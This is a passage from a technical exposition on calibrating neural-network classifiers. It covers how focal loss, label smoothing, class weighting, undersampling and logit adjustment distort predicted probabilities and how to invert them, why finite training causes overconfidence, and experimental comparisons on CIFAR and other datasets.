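At q = 0.627 and γ = 2, this gives odds of 1.68 × 2.38 = 4.0, which correspond to a probability of 0.8. Applying the map requires only the value of γ used in training, not held-out data. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the map never changes the predicted class.

Komisarenko and Kull also show that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss applied to the output of this map. One can think of focal training as ordinary training of a network with a fixed final layer that raises its confidence. This layer is removed before the network is used, which leaves the network underconfident. *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) extends the result to other losses that depend only on the probability given to the correct class. If such a loss is smooth, η_k is inversely proportional to its steepness at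 q_k, by the equal-slopes argument.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested the correction by training small networks on artificial data with one input variable, three classes and a known η. The network trained with cross-entropy reproduced η well, while those trained with focal loss were underconfident, more so with γ = 5 than with γ = 1. The correction brought both the calibration error and the distance from η close to zero. Temperature scaling moved the predictions closer to η but left a large gap.

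With two classes, temperature scaling does much better. For each γ, Komisarenko and Kull looked for the temperature that came closest to the focal calibration map, and the two differed by less than 0.001 in probability. The best temperatures lie close to a straight line:

1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85

These temperatures are below 1 for the usual values of γ, because temperature scaling has to make the predictions more extreme. For γ = 2, the line gives T = 0.36, which turns 0.627 into 0.806 and 0.154 into 0.009. A temperature chosen for γ = 2 alone, T = 0.373, is more accurate and gives 0.800 and 0.0102. The line is only a rule of thumb, and at γ = 0, where no correction is necessary, it gives T = 0.85 instead of 1.

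Komisarenko and Kull also prove that the map always lies between temperature scaling with temperature 1/(γ + 1) and with temperature 1/(γ + 1 − ½ ln(γ + 1)). For γ = 4 these temperatures are 0.2 and 0.238, and a numerical search over logits from −20 to 20 narrowed the range to between 0.206 and 0.218. A developer without held-out data could therefore still pick a reasonable temperature from γ alone.

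The two-class rule doesn't hold for more classes. For three classes, Komisarenko finds that the closest temperature is 0.81 at γ = 1 and 0.46 at γ = 3, whereas the two-class line gives 0.56 and 0.27. (He chose the three-class temperatures by average squared distance, not by the largest gap, which may explain part of the difference.) With many classes, no single temperature works for every input. In the 93-class example, correcting the prediction of 0.08 takes a temperature of about 1.08, which lowers the confidence. For an input with only two possible classes, the same network would need a temperature of about 0.28, which raises the confidence. The focal calibration map is correct for both inputs.

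### A loss with the opposite effect

Other losses make the ideal prediction too extreme. One is generalised cross-entropy, which *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) describes as robust to wrong labels. The loss is (1 − q^s) / s, where q is the probability given to the correct class and s is between 0 and 1. Its slope is −q^(s−1), so at the minimum η_k q_k^(s−1) is the same for every class, where η_k is the true probability of class k. This makes q_k proportional to η_k^(1/(1−s)), and because the exponent is greater than 1, the predicted probabilities are more extreme than the true ones.

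With s = 0.5, the exponent is 2. The odds of 4 to 1 for the first message become 16 to 1, so the network predicts 0.941 instead of 0.8. For the second message it predicts 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Raising the probabilities to a power multiplies the logits by a constant, so temperature scaling can reverse it. A temperature of 1/(1 − s), here 2, restores η for any number of classes.

As s approaches 1, the loss approaches the absolute difference, which is not a proper loss, and the ideal prediction approaches complete certainty in the most likely class.

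### Label smoothing

Label smoothing leaves cross-entropy alone and changes the targets, to 1 − α + α/K for the labelled class and α/K for the others. Over many examples with the same features, class k is the labelled class in a share η_k of them, so its average target is (1 − α)η_k + α/K. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so the lowest expected loss comes from predicting exactly this average:

q_k = (1 − α)η_k + α/K

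With α = 0.1 and two classes, a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77, and 0.01 becomes 0.009 + 0.05 = 0.059. An ideally trained network's predictions all lie between 0.05 and 0.95. If a platform removed only messages with a predicted probability of harm above 0.96, this network would never trigger a removal, even for a message that was certainly harmful.

Label smoothing lowers probabilities above 1/K and raises those below it, so its effect on a given probability depends on the number of classes, K. With a thousand classes and α = 0.1, a probability of 0.8 falls to 0.7201. A probability of 0.01 also falls, to 0.0091, because it is ten times 1/K. The most likely class always has a probability of at least 1/K, so the ideal minimiser is never overconfident. It also preserves the order of the classes for each input and the order of the inputs for each class, because each prediction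 depends only on its own η_k.

A second convention gives the labelled class 1 − α and divides α among the other K − 1 classes, so the same α means stronger smoothing. With two classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.9 instead of 0.95, the predictions for the two messages become 0.74 and 0.108, and all predictions must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. This is equivalent to α = 0.2 under the original convention. Multiplying α by K/(K − 1) converts the second convention into the original one, and the difference is negligible with a thousand classes.

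The inverse is a straight line, η_k = (q_k − α/K) / (1 − α). For a real network, the result can fall below 0 or above 1. For example, with α = 0.1 and two classes, a prediction of 0.97 would give 1.02. Such a prediction shows that the network has not reached the ideal minimiser for that input, and cutting the result off at 1 would only hide the problem.

Temperature scaling can't undo label smoothing exactly. Turning 0.77 back into 0.8 takes a temperature of 0.87, but turning 0.059 back into 0.01 takes 0.60. With two classes, Platt scaling's intercept doesn't help, because the distortion is symmetric around 0.5. A temperature fitted on held-out data would be a compromise, most accurate where most of the data are.

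### Class weighting

With two classes, suppose the loss on each harmful message has weight w and the loss on each harmless one has weight 1. The expected loss is

−wη ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q),

and its slope is zero when wη / q = (1 − η) / (1 − q). Rearranging gives

q / (1 − q) = w × η / (1 − η).

A class weight therefore multiplies the odds by w. On a platform with 1% harmful messages, weighting each class by one over its frequency gives w = 99. The message with η = 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99, which become 1 to 1, so the network predicts 0.5. The message with η = 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, which become 396 to 1, or a probability of 0.997. Unlike focal loss, class weighting raises both predictions.

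The prediction of 0.5 would be correct on a different platform, where half of the messages were harmful but the messages within each class looked the same as they do on this one. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (Guéneau, Celisse and Delange, 2026) shows this by splitting the log-odds into two parts. One part depends on how much more common the input's features are among positive cases than among negative ones, and the other depends only on the class proportions. Changing the proportions adds the same constant to the log-odds of every input, so the ranking of inputs stays the same.

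Guéneau and colleagues relate class weighting to this result by treating each weighted example as several copies. In their simulation, weighted logistic regression gave predictions close to those of the unweighted model with only its intercept changed.

With more than two classes, q_k is proportional to w_k η_k. The predicted probability of a class then depends on the weights of the other classes, and weighting can change how inputs rank by that probability. Suppose harmless messages have a weight of 1, harassment 10 and threats 100. Message A has a 0.2 probability of being harassment and is otherwise harmless. Message B has a 0.3 probability of being harassment, 0.6 of being harmless and 0.1 of being a threat. The weighted network gives harassment a probability of 2 / 2.8 = 0.71 for message A and 3 / 13.6 = 0.22 for message B, even though message B is more likely to be harassment.

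With two classes, we recover η by dividing the odds by w or, equivalently, subtracting ln w from the logit. With more classes, we divide each q_k by its weight and rescale the results to sum to one.

### Undersampling

Undersampling keeps all the positive examples and a random share r of the negative ones. Out of a hundred messages with η = 0.01, one is harmful and 99 are harmless. With r = 1/99, about one harmless message remains, so about half of the remaining messages are harmful, and cross-entropy on the reduced data leads to a prediction of 0.5. In general, undersampling multiplies the odds by 1/r, so r = 1/99 has the same ideal minimiser as w = 99. The message with η = 0.8 again gets a prediction of 0.997.

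Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give the inverse, which earlier researchers derived from Bayes' rule:

η = rq / (1 − q + rq)

With q = 0.5 and r = 1/99, this gives 0.01. Copying each harmful message 99 times has the same effect on the ideal minimiser as keeping only one in 99 harmless messages. With limited data, the two methods differ because undersampling discards most of the harmless examples.

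Subtracting a constant from the log-odds is not enough to correct for methods that invent new examples. SMOTE, a popular one, creates artificial examples of the rare class by mixing existing ones, which changes what the class looks like as well as how common it is. Guéneau and colleagues model such methods as changes to the distribution of features within each class, which shift the log-odds by different amounts for different inputs. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) studies SMOTE with ensembles of decision trees and recommends following resampling with recalibration on data whenever decisions depend on the probabilities.

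### Logit adjustment

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, deal with rare classes inside the softmax. During training they add τ ln π_k to the logit of each class, where π_k is the share of the training data in class k and τ is usually 1. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the adjusted logits:

−ln [exp(z_y + τ ln π_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k + τ ln π_k)],

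where y is the correct class. A class with 1% of the data has ln 0.01 = −4.6 added to its logit, so the network has to produce a higher raw logit to reach the same probability. After training, the developer drops the adjustment and uses the raw logits.

Since cross-entropy is strictly proper, the adjusted logits give the true probabilities η_k in the ideal case. The raw logits give probabilities proportional to η_k / π_k^τ. With τ = 1, these are the same probabilities that result from weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency, and the two messages again get 0.997 and 0.5. Adding the adjustment back to the raw logits recovers the true probabilities. A developer can therefore use the raw logits to pick a class and the adjusted logits to report a probability, both from the same network.

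Menon and colleagues want to minimise the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for each class. The best prediction under this measure is the class with the largest η_k / π_k, which is also the class with the largest raw logit when τ = 1. Cortes and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails for other values of τ. For example, if a message has η = 0.05, five times the platform's average, the network gives it a 0.84 probability of being harmful with τ = 1 but only 0.34 with τ = 0.5, so the predicted class changes.

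The developer can also apply the same shift after training, by training with ordinary cross-entropy and then subtracting τ ln π_k from each logit before picking a class. The two versions are equivalent in the ideal case, but Menon and colleagues note that they can differ for neural networks, whose training may reach different solutions. They also warn that a network's probabilities may need calibrating before the shift.

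Weighting and logit adjustment are both special cases of the vector-scaling loss, which *A Unified Generalization Analysis of Re-Weighting and Logit-Adjustment for Imbalanced Learning* (2023) analyses. This loss gives each class a weight a_k, multiplies its logit z_k by a factor b_k and adds a shift d_k. By the same argument as before, the softmax of b_k z_k + d_k is proportional to a_k η_k. To recover η, the developer computes this softmax, divides each class's result by a_k and rescales the results to sum to 1.

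When the factors b_k differ between classes, the raw logits alone don't determine a meaningful probability. Adding c / b_k to each raw logit leaves the loss unchanged for any number c but changes the softmax of the raw logits. So if the developer dropped the factors and shifts, two networks with the same loss could produce different probabilities for the same message.

### Choosing a correction

The table shows the predictions for the two messages under each loss, assuming two classes and a base rate of 1%. The last two columns show the result of applying temperature scaling or Platt scaling to the logit.

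| Training method | η = 0.8 | η = 0.01 | Exact inverse | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.800 | 0.010 | None needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.627 | 0.154 | Focal calibration map | Nearly exact | Nearly exact |
| Generalised cross-entropy, s = 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.0001 | Divide the logit by 2 | Exact | Exact |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.059 | (q − 0.05) / 0.9 | Approximate | Approximate |
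| Class weighting, w = 99 | 0.997 | 0.500 | Divide the odds by 99 | Fails | Exact |
| Undersampling, r = 1/99 | 0.997 | 0.500 | Divide the odds by 99 | Fails | Exact |
| Logit adjustment, τ = 1, raw logits | 0.997 | 0.500 | Put the adjustment back | Fails | Exact |

Temperature scaling fails after class weighting because the weighting adds a constant to the logit, which only an intercept can remove. Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −ln 99 (about −4.6) exactly restores the probabilities for both messages.

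This works only if the formula uses the logit. Phelps and colleagues note that many studies instead apply Platt scaling to a model's predicted probability, which means fitting a straight line between q and the log-odds of the event. They prove that this version can't calibrate a model that has perfectly learned the undersampled data. Suppose the line gives the right probability for both test messages. A third message, whose η of 0.1 lies between theirs, gets a prediction of 0.917 from the undersampled model, and the line turns this into 0.60 instead of 0.1.

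Phelps and colleagues prove that fitting the line to the probability is still valid when the model's own error pushes its predictions towards 0.5 along a certain S-shaped curve. Because developers rarely know the shape of the error in advance, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a flexible smooth curve to the logit. With enough data, this curve becomes a straight line if a straight line is correct.

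The exact inverses need no extra data, but they correct only the distortion caused by the loss. If a weighted network predicts 0.7 where the ideal minimiser would predict 0.5, dividing the odds by 99 gives 0.023 instead of the correct 0.01. A correction fitted on held-out data can also reduce the network's own errors. The held-out data must have the original class proportions, because a correction fitted on rebalanced data would not remove the class-weighting error.

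All these inverses return η for the population that the training data came from. If the network is used on a platform where 5% of messages are harmful, each message's odds of being harmful rise by a factor of 5.2, so the two messages have true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.01. This adjustment assumes that harmful messages look the same on both platforms, and that harmless ones do too. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) identifies the same assumption behind logit adjustment and argues that it is hard to rely on for rare classes, which have few training examples.

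Developers often combine changes to the loss, and the order of the corrections then matters. If a developer trains a network with both a class weight of w = 99 and focal loss with γ = 2, the class weight first changes the odds and focal loss then pulls the resulting probability towards 0.5. The network gives 0.5 to the message with η = 0.01 and 0.90 to the message with η = 0.8. To undo this, the developer applies the focal calibration map first and then divides the odds by 99. Reversing the order would give the message with η = 0.8 a probability below 0.002. Platt scaling on the logit can approximate both corrections at once, with a slope of about 2.7 for focal loss and an intercept of about −4.6 for the class weight.

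## Why finite training makes networks overconfident

With unlimited data, cross-entropy would give the true class probabilities, and focal loss would usually give probabilities that are too cautious. In practice, cross-entropy often gives overconfident probabilities, and focal loss often gives better calibrated ones. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained the same image network with each loss. The network trained with cross-entropy needed a temperature of 2.5 to correct its overconfidence, while the one trained with focal loss (γ = 3) needed only 1.1. These results differ from the unlimited-data case because a real training set is finite and usually gives each input a single label.

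### One label per input

Real messages seldom repeat, so each one usually has only one label in the training data. If that label is "harmful", cross-entropy on the message is lowest at a prediction of 1, even if its η is only 0.8. The network learns intermediate probabilities only if it makes similar predictions for similar messages, but a large network can instead fit each label separately.

A small network that stops training early may not become overconfident. Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, replaced 40% of the training labels for images of handwritten digits with random wrong ones and kept the version of each network that did best on clean validation images. Networks trained with cross-entropy classified 91.5% of the clean test images correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.391. Overconfidence can contribute at most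 the error rate, 0.085, to the ECE, so most of the ECE came from underconfidence. The networks had probably learned the label frequencies in the training set, where only 60% of the labels were right.

A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging its weights. Multiplying all the weights and intercepts of the last layer by a number s > 1 multiplies every logit by s, which makes every prediction more confident without changing any predicted class. The table shows the effect on a two-class network that correctly classifies all its training images and 95% of its test images. For simplicity, every logit is 1 or −1 before scaling.

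| Scale s | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.363 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.227 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.199 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.257 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.00005 | 0.500 | 0.050 |

The training loss keeps falling as s grows, so training keeps enlarging the weights. The test loss is lowest near s = 3, where confidence matches the accuracy of 95%. Beyond that, the test loss rises because the loss on each mistake grows, reaching 10 at s = 10. By then nearly every prediction has a confidence of 1, and the ECE equals the error rate.

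### Overfitting in a real network

Mukhoti and colleagues saw the same pattern in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it for 350 epochs (passes through the training images) and cut the size of the weight updates tenfold after epoch 150 and again after epoch 250. The training loss broadly fell throughout, but the test loss and test ECE rose after epoch 150.

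They then separated the test images the network classified correctly from those it misclassified. The loss on the correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase in loss came from the misclassified ones. The network's predictions became more concentrated on a single class in both groups, so it grew more confident in its mistakes as well as in its correct answers. In their main results, the same kind of network finished with a test error of 4.95% and an ECE of 4.35%, close to the limit in the last row of the table.

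Mukhoti and colleagues tried stopping training early, at the point where the cross-entropy network had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on validation images. This improved the network's calibration but made its test error significantly higher, because it was still learning to classify images better after its calibration had begun to worsen.

In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) examined how much of this deterioration depends on reusing the same images. They trained networks to tell cars from trucks, using images from a collection of five million synthetic ones. One network trained on the same 10,000 images a hundred times. Early in training, it was well calibrated on test images even though it still misclassified more than 20% of them. By about the thousandth batch it was overconfident, and by the four-thousandth its test ECE was close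 to its test error. Another network received new images in every epoch, and its test ECE stayed low throughout. Both networks used cross-entropy, so the loss alone does not explain the overconfidence.

Carrell and colleagues also compared calibration on training images with calibration on test images for several kinds of network. With cross-entropy, the ECE on the training images was close to zero, even for networks that still misclassified many of them. The difference between the training and test ECE was no larger than the difference between the training and test error. This suggests that anything that narrows the gap in error, such as more data or a smaller network, should also limit overconfidence. They present both findings as regularities that they expect in most settings, but not in all.

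### How focal loss slows the growth of confidence

Mukhoti and colleagues point out that when each input has one label, focal loss, like cross-entropy, is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 1. Focal loss changes how strongly training pushes the network towards that probability.

The difference is the factor φ(q) from the previous section, where q is the probability given to the correct class. Focal loss multiplies the gradient of cross-entropy (the direction and size of the change it makes to the weights) by this factor. With γ = 3, φ is 1.29 at q = 0.1, about 1 at q = 0.25, 0.38 at q = 0.5 and 0.004 at q = 0.9.

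Focal loss makes the final approach to certainty extremely slow. If training adjusted a single logit in small steps at a constant learning rate, raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 would take about 70,000 times as long with focal loss at γ = 3 as with cross-entropy. The ratio would be different in a real network, where all the examples share weights, but a training run of a few hundred epochs can easily end well before focal loss reaches its minimum.

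Mukhoti and colleagues offer two explanations for the better calibration. The first is that focal loss limits the size of the weights. They tracked the last-layer weights of four networks, one trained with cross-entropy and three with focal loss. The focal-loss networks had larger weights at first, as expected when φ is above 1. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, and the cross-entropy network had the largest weights while it was becoming miscalibrated. The loss on misclassified test images also rose much less in the focal-loss networks.

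They also used φ to choose γ separately for each example. Their schedule, FLSD-53, sets γ to 5 when the correct class has a probability below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise, because φ crosses 1 near that probability. They warned that a γ of 7 or more would make the gradient vanish while predictions were still ambiguous, causing training to fail. This seems too pessimistic, since Komisarenko and Kull later trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with γ = 7 and reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for cross-entropy.

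The second explanation is an entropy bonus. Entropy is a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that, for γ of at least 1, focal loss is never lower than cross-entropy minus γ times the entropy of the prediction, and they infer that minimising focal loss also raises the entropy. With a single label, only the correct class contributes to the entropy term, and the inequality becomes

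−(1 − q)^γ ln q ≥ −ln q + γq ln q.

With γ = 3, the lower bound on focal loss is smallest at q = 0.63, but focal loss itself keeps falling until q = 1. The inequality therefore doesn't show that focal loss rewards cautious predictions on the training examples. The explanation based on weights is more convincing because it follows from the exact gradient and fits the measured reversal.

Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, argue that focal loss reduces curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. They conjecture that lower curvature improves calibration. They trained several kinds of image network on CIFAR-100 and found that the curvature of the validation loss fell steadily as γ rose, but the ECE was lowest at γ = 3 or 4 for most of the networks and near γ = 10 for a vision transformer. Reducing the curvature further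 can therefore make calibration worse.

Low curvature also doesn't rule out overconfidence, because the second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a two-class logit is q(1 − q), which approaches zero as the network becomes certain. Kimura and Naganuma tested the effect of curvature more directly by adding a penalty on it to cross-entropy, and the ECE fell as the penalty grew. However, they used only a small two-layer network, and the penalty may also restrain the weights, so it remains unclear whether curvature has an effect of its own.

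### Underconfidence in training can offset overconfidence in testing

Komisarenko and Kull explain the result by showing that focal loss is a proper loss applied to the output of a confidence-raising map. Training with focal loss makes the mapped predictions roughly calibrated on the training set, so the network's own predictions are underconfident there. This underconfidence helps compensate for the network's lower accuracy on new inputs. A network trained with cross-entropy lacks it and becomes overconfident on those inputs.

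This explanation also depends on limited training. If a network reached a probability of 1 on every training example, the map would leave the predictions at 1 and there would be no underconfidence. Small gradients and penalties on large weights keep real networks from reaching this point.

Komisarenko and Kull estimate the offset by multiplying two temperatures. Networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5. For the usual values of γ, the focal calibration map resembles temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5. A network trained with focal loss should therefore need a temperature of roughly their product, which is close to 1 and agrees with the temperatures other researchers had reported.

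Temperatures from individual datasets allow a stricter check. In the table, the predicted temperature for focal loss with γ = 3 is the cross-entropy temperature multiplied by 0.4 to 0.5. The exception is SST Binary, a set of film-review sentences, where the multiplier is 0.27 because that value is more accurate for two classes. The image networks are all ResNet-50s, and the researchers chose the actual temperatures to minimise the ECE on validation data.

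| Dataset | Results from | Classes | Cross-entropy | Focal, predicted | Focal, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST Binary | Mukhoti and colleagues | 2 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mukhoti and colleagues | 10 | 2.5 | 1.00–1.25 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Komisarenko and Kull | 10 | 1.72 | 0.69–0.86 | 0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Mukhoti and colleagues | 20 | 3.4 | 1.36–1.70 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mukhoti and colleagues | 100 | 2.1 | 0.84–1.05 | 1.1 |
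| CIFAR-100 | Komisarenko and Kull | 100 | 1.45 | 0.58–0.73 | 0.91 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Mukhoti and colleagues | 200 | 1.4 | 0.56–0.70 | 1.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Komisarenko and Kull | 200 | 1.40 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.98 |

The prediction is good for up to twenty classes. With a hundred or more classes, the measured temperatures are higher than predicted, so focal loss caused less underconfidence than calculated. One likely reason is that no single temperature represents the focal map when there are many classes, especially for predictions that spread their probability widely.

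By the same calculation, when the gap between training and test performance is small, a network trained with cross-entropy would need a temperature near 1, and one trained with focal loss would need about 0.4 to 0.5. Focal loss would make the network underconfident because there would be no overconfidence to offset. Training with focal loss on new images in every epoch, as Carrell and colleagues did with cross-entropy, would test this directly.

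Focal loss can also overcorrect a network that does need correcting, as it did on SST Binary. The network trained with cross-entropy was overconfident, with an ECE of 7.4%, but the one trained with focal loss at γ = 3 was underconfident, with an ECE of 16.1%. On CIFAR-10, Komisarenko and Kull likewise found that the temperature fell from 0.77 at γ = 3 to 0.44 at γ = 7. A value of γ that suits one dataset may therefore be too large for another, even with the same number of training epochs.

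### What theory guarantees for proper losses

A proper loss can leave a model miscalibrated even without overfitting. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which logistic regression is miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Half the cases are negative, with a single feature x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is 0 below x = −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

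Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. Cross-entropy is lowest for a curve close to 1 / (1 + exp(−1.45x)). This curve predicts 0.79 at x = 0.9, where half the cases are positive, and 0.83 at x = 1.1, where all of them are. Logistic regression could instead predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but have higher cross-entropy.

Błasiok and colleagues show that, for any strictly proper loss, a two-class model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing of its predictions, such as temperature scaling, could lower its expected loss. A model can meet this condition even if its loss is far from the lowest possible.

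They also prove a version for models that are nearly calibrated. It uses squared loss and allows only gradual adjustments: if two predictions differ by 0.01, the amounts added to them can differ by at most 0.01. Let G be the largest reduction in expected loss that such an adjustment could achieve. Then

smCE² ≤ G ≤ 2 × smCE,

where smCE is the smooth calibration error. Suppose a model gives every message a 0.8 probability of being harmful and 70% of them are. Changing the prediction to 0.7 lowers the squared loss by 0.01, and the smooth calibration error is 0.1, so the first inequality holds exactly. A similar result covers cross-entropy, with the adjustments applied to the logits.

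A deep network could make many such adjustments itself with a few extra layers, while logistic regression can't because its curve has a fixed shape. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained deep network to have made any easy improvement already, but their argument is heuristic. The theorem requires that no such adjustment could noticeably lower the expected loss on new inputs, while training only lowers the loss on the training set.

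Image networks that memorise a small training set don't meet the condition. Komisarenko and Kull's cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10 had their lowest validation loss at a temperature of 1.59, so a simple adjustment still reduced that loss. Language models are more likely to meet the condition in their first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next token and may pass through a huge text corpus only once. Almost every batch is then new to the model, so lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on unseen text.

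*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea to predict when language models will be calibrated about the meaning of their answers. The researchers assume that no easily learned adjustment would lower the model's loss, which they consider plausible but don't prove. The assumption has to hold for each kind of question used to measure calibration, because a model could have no easy improvements left on its training text as a whole and still be miscalibrated on trivia. It also applies only before further training with rewards, which has a different objective.

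Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a guarantee for training on a finite dataset. L2 regularisation adds λ times the squared norm of the model, a measure of its size, to the average loss. For squared loss, they show that

smCE on the training set ≤ √(λ + optimisation error),

where the optimisation error is how far the result is from the lowest possible regularised loss. With λ = 0.01 and perfect optimisation, the smooth calibration error on the training set is at most 0.1. The bound for new data adds a term that grows with the complexity of the set of possible models and another that shrinks as the dataset grows.

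The proof assumes two classes and a set of models of limited complexity. It also assumes that gradually adjusting the predictions of any model in the set gives another model in the set. Fujisawa and Futami examine this assumption for kernel methods, which base predictions on similarity to the training examples. Only one of the cases they study satisfies it, a kernel with a single input variable. They prove a weaker bound for many other kernels, but it is loose. With a million examples, a kernel whose values never exceed 1 and the best choice of λ, the bound guarantees only that the smooth calibration error is below about 0.38 with 95% probability.

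These results don't guarantee that large neural networks are well calibrated. Developers often train such networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights rather than the norm of the function that the network computes. Large networks are also usually trained on tasks with many classes, a case that Fujisawa and Futami leave to future work. Their experiments do support moderate regularisation. On artificial data, an intermediate λ gave kernel ridge regression its lowest calibration error. With kernel logistic regression, a very large λ also brought the error close to zero, but only because the model predicted the base rate for every input.

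For focal loss, the condition found by Błasiok and colleagues applies to the output of the focal calibration map, because Komisarenko and Kull's proper loss is computed on that output. If no post-processing could lower a two-class network's focal loss on new inputs, the mapped predictions would be calibrated and the raw ones underconfident, so a developer should apply the map. In an overfitted network where the overconfidence from overfitting already cancels the underconfidence from focal loss, the map would bring the overconfidence back, so the developer should instead fit a temperature on held-out data.

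## Experiments that train the same network with different losses

When two networks have the same architecture, data and training schedule but different losses, any difference in their calibration comes from the losses or from the randomness of training, which only repeated runs can measure. The comparison should also include cross-entropy with temperature scaling, because developers can apply temperature scaling to any trained network with very little computation, and a modified loss improves on this baseline only if its calibration is better.

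Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. Each has 10,000 test images, and this limits how small a difference in expected calibration error (ECE) means anything. With 15 bins, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated network an average ECE of up to about

0.8 × √(15 × a(1 − a) / n),

where a is the accuracy and n the number of test predictions. The limit is 1.3 percentage points at an accuracy of 77%, which is typical for CIFAR-100, and 0.7 points at 95%, which is typical for CIFAR-10.

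### Cross-entropy with temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues kept cross-entropy as the loss and varied the network, so their results serve as a baseline for later experiments with other losses. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%. Making a network deeper or wider raised its ECE, and so did reducing weight decay, the penalty on large weights.

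Temperature scaling lowered the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. It helped in 18 of the 19 combinations of network and dataset that Guo and colleagues tested. The exception was a network that was already well calibrated on a set of news articles.

More flexible corrections did no better than temperature scaling on images. Vector scaling gives each class its own factor and intercept, but the fitted factors were almost equal, so it did nearly the same thing as a single temperature. Most of the miscalibration therefore came from the overall scale of the logits, which one number could correct. Matrix scaling also lets each logit influence the others, which requires fitting 10,100 numbers for 100 classes. Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them on, and the ResNet's ECE rose to 25.5%.

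They also found that calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay, well past the point of best accuracy. A researcher who tunes weight decay only for accuracy can therefore underestimate how well calibrated a network trained with cross-entropy can be.

### Label smoothing

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton compared label smoothing with temperature scaling on two image tasks and one translation task. For translation, they measured the calibration of the network's next-token probabilities, given a correct translation up to that point.

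| Task and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, temperature scaled | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% (T = 1.9) | 2.4% (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% (T = 1.4) | 3.5% (α = 0.1) |
| English to German, Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% (T = 1.13) | 1.9% (α = 0.1) |

Label smoothing at least halved the ECE in each case, but temperature scaling reduced it slightly more every time. At least on ImageNet, α was not tuned extensively, so a better value might have closed the gap there. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and staying at 80.9% on ImageNet.

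The translation results show that ECE alone is not enough to judge a loss. The network trained with label smoothing had a lower ECE than the one trained without it, but its cross-entropy on new text was worse, and no choice of temperature for either network reversed this. Part of the increase in cross-entropy comes directly from the smoothed targets. With α = 0.1 and a large vocabulary, a network that matches its targets never gives the right token a probability above about 0.9, so its cross-entropy is about 0.105 even when the next token is certain. Label smoothing still improved the translations themselves, and temperature scaling could not reproduce that improvement.

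### Focal loss against other losses

Mukhoti and colleagues ran the comparison that later work builds on. They trained eleven combinations of network and dataset: four kinds of image network on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), and two text networks. They trained each one with cross-entropy, label smoothing, the Brier score, focal loss with γ = 3, and FLSD-53, their schedule for choosing γ for each example. They also tried adding to cross-entropy a penalty called the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), which measures miscalibration on the training examples and is meant to reduce it directly.

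The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Loss | ECE before scaling | Fitted T | ECE after scaling | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 17.5% | 2.1 | 3.4% | 23.3% |
| Cross-entropy with MMCE | 15.3% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 23.2% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | 7.8% | 1.1 | 4.0% | 23.4% |
| Brier score | 6.5% | 1.1 | 3.6% | 23.4% |
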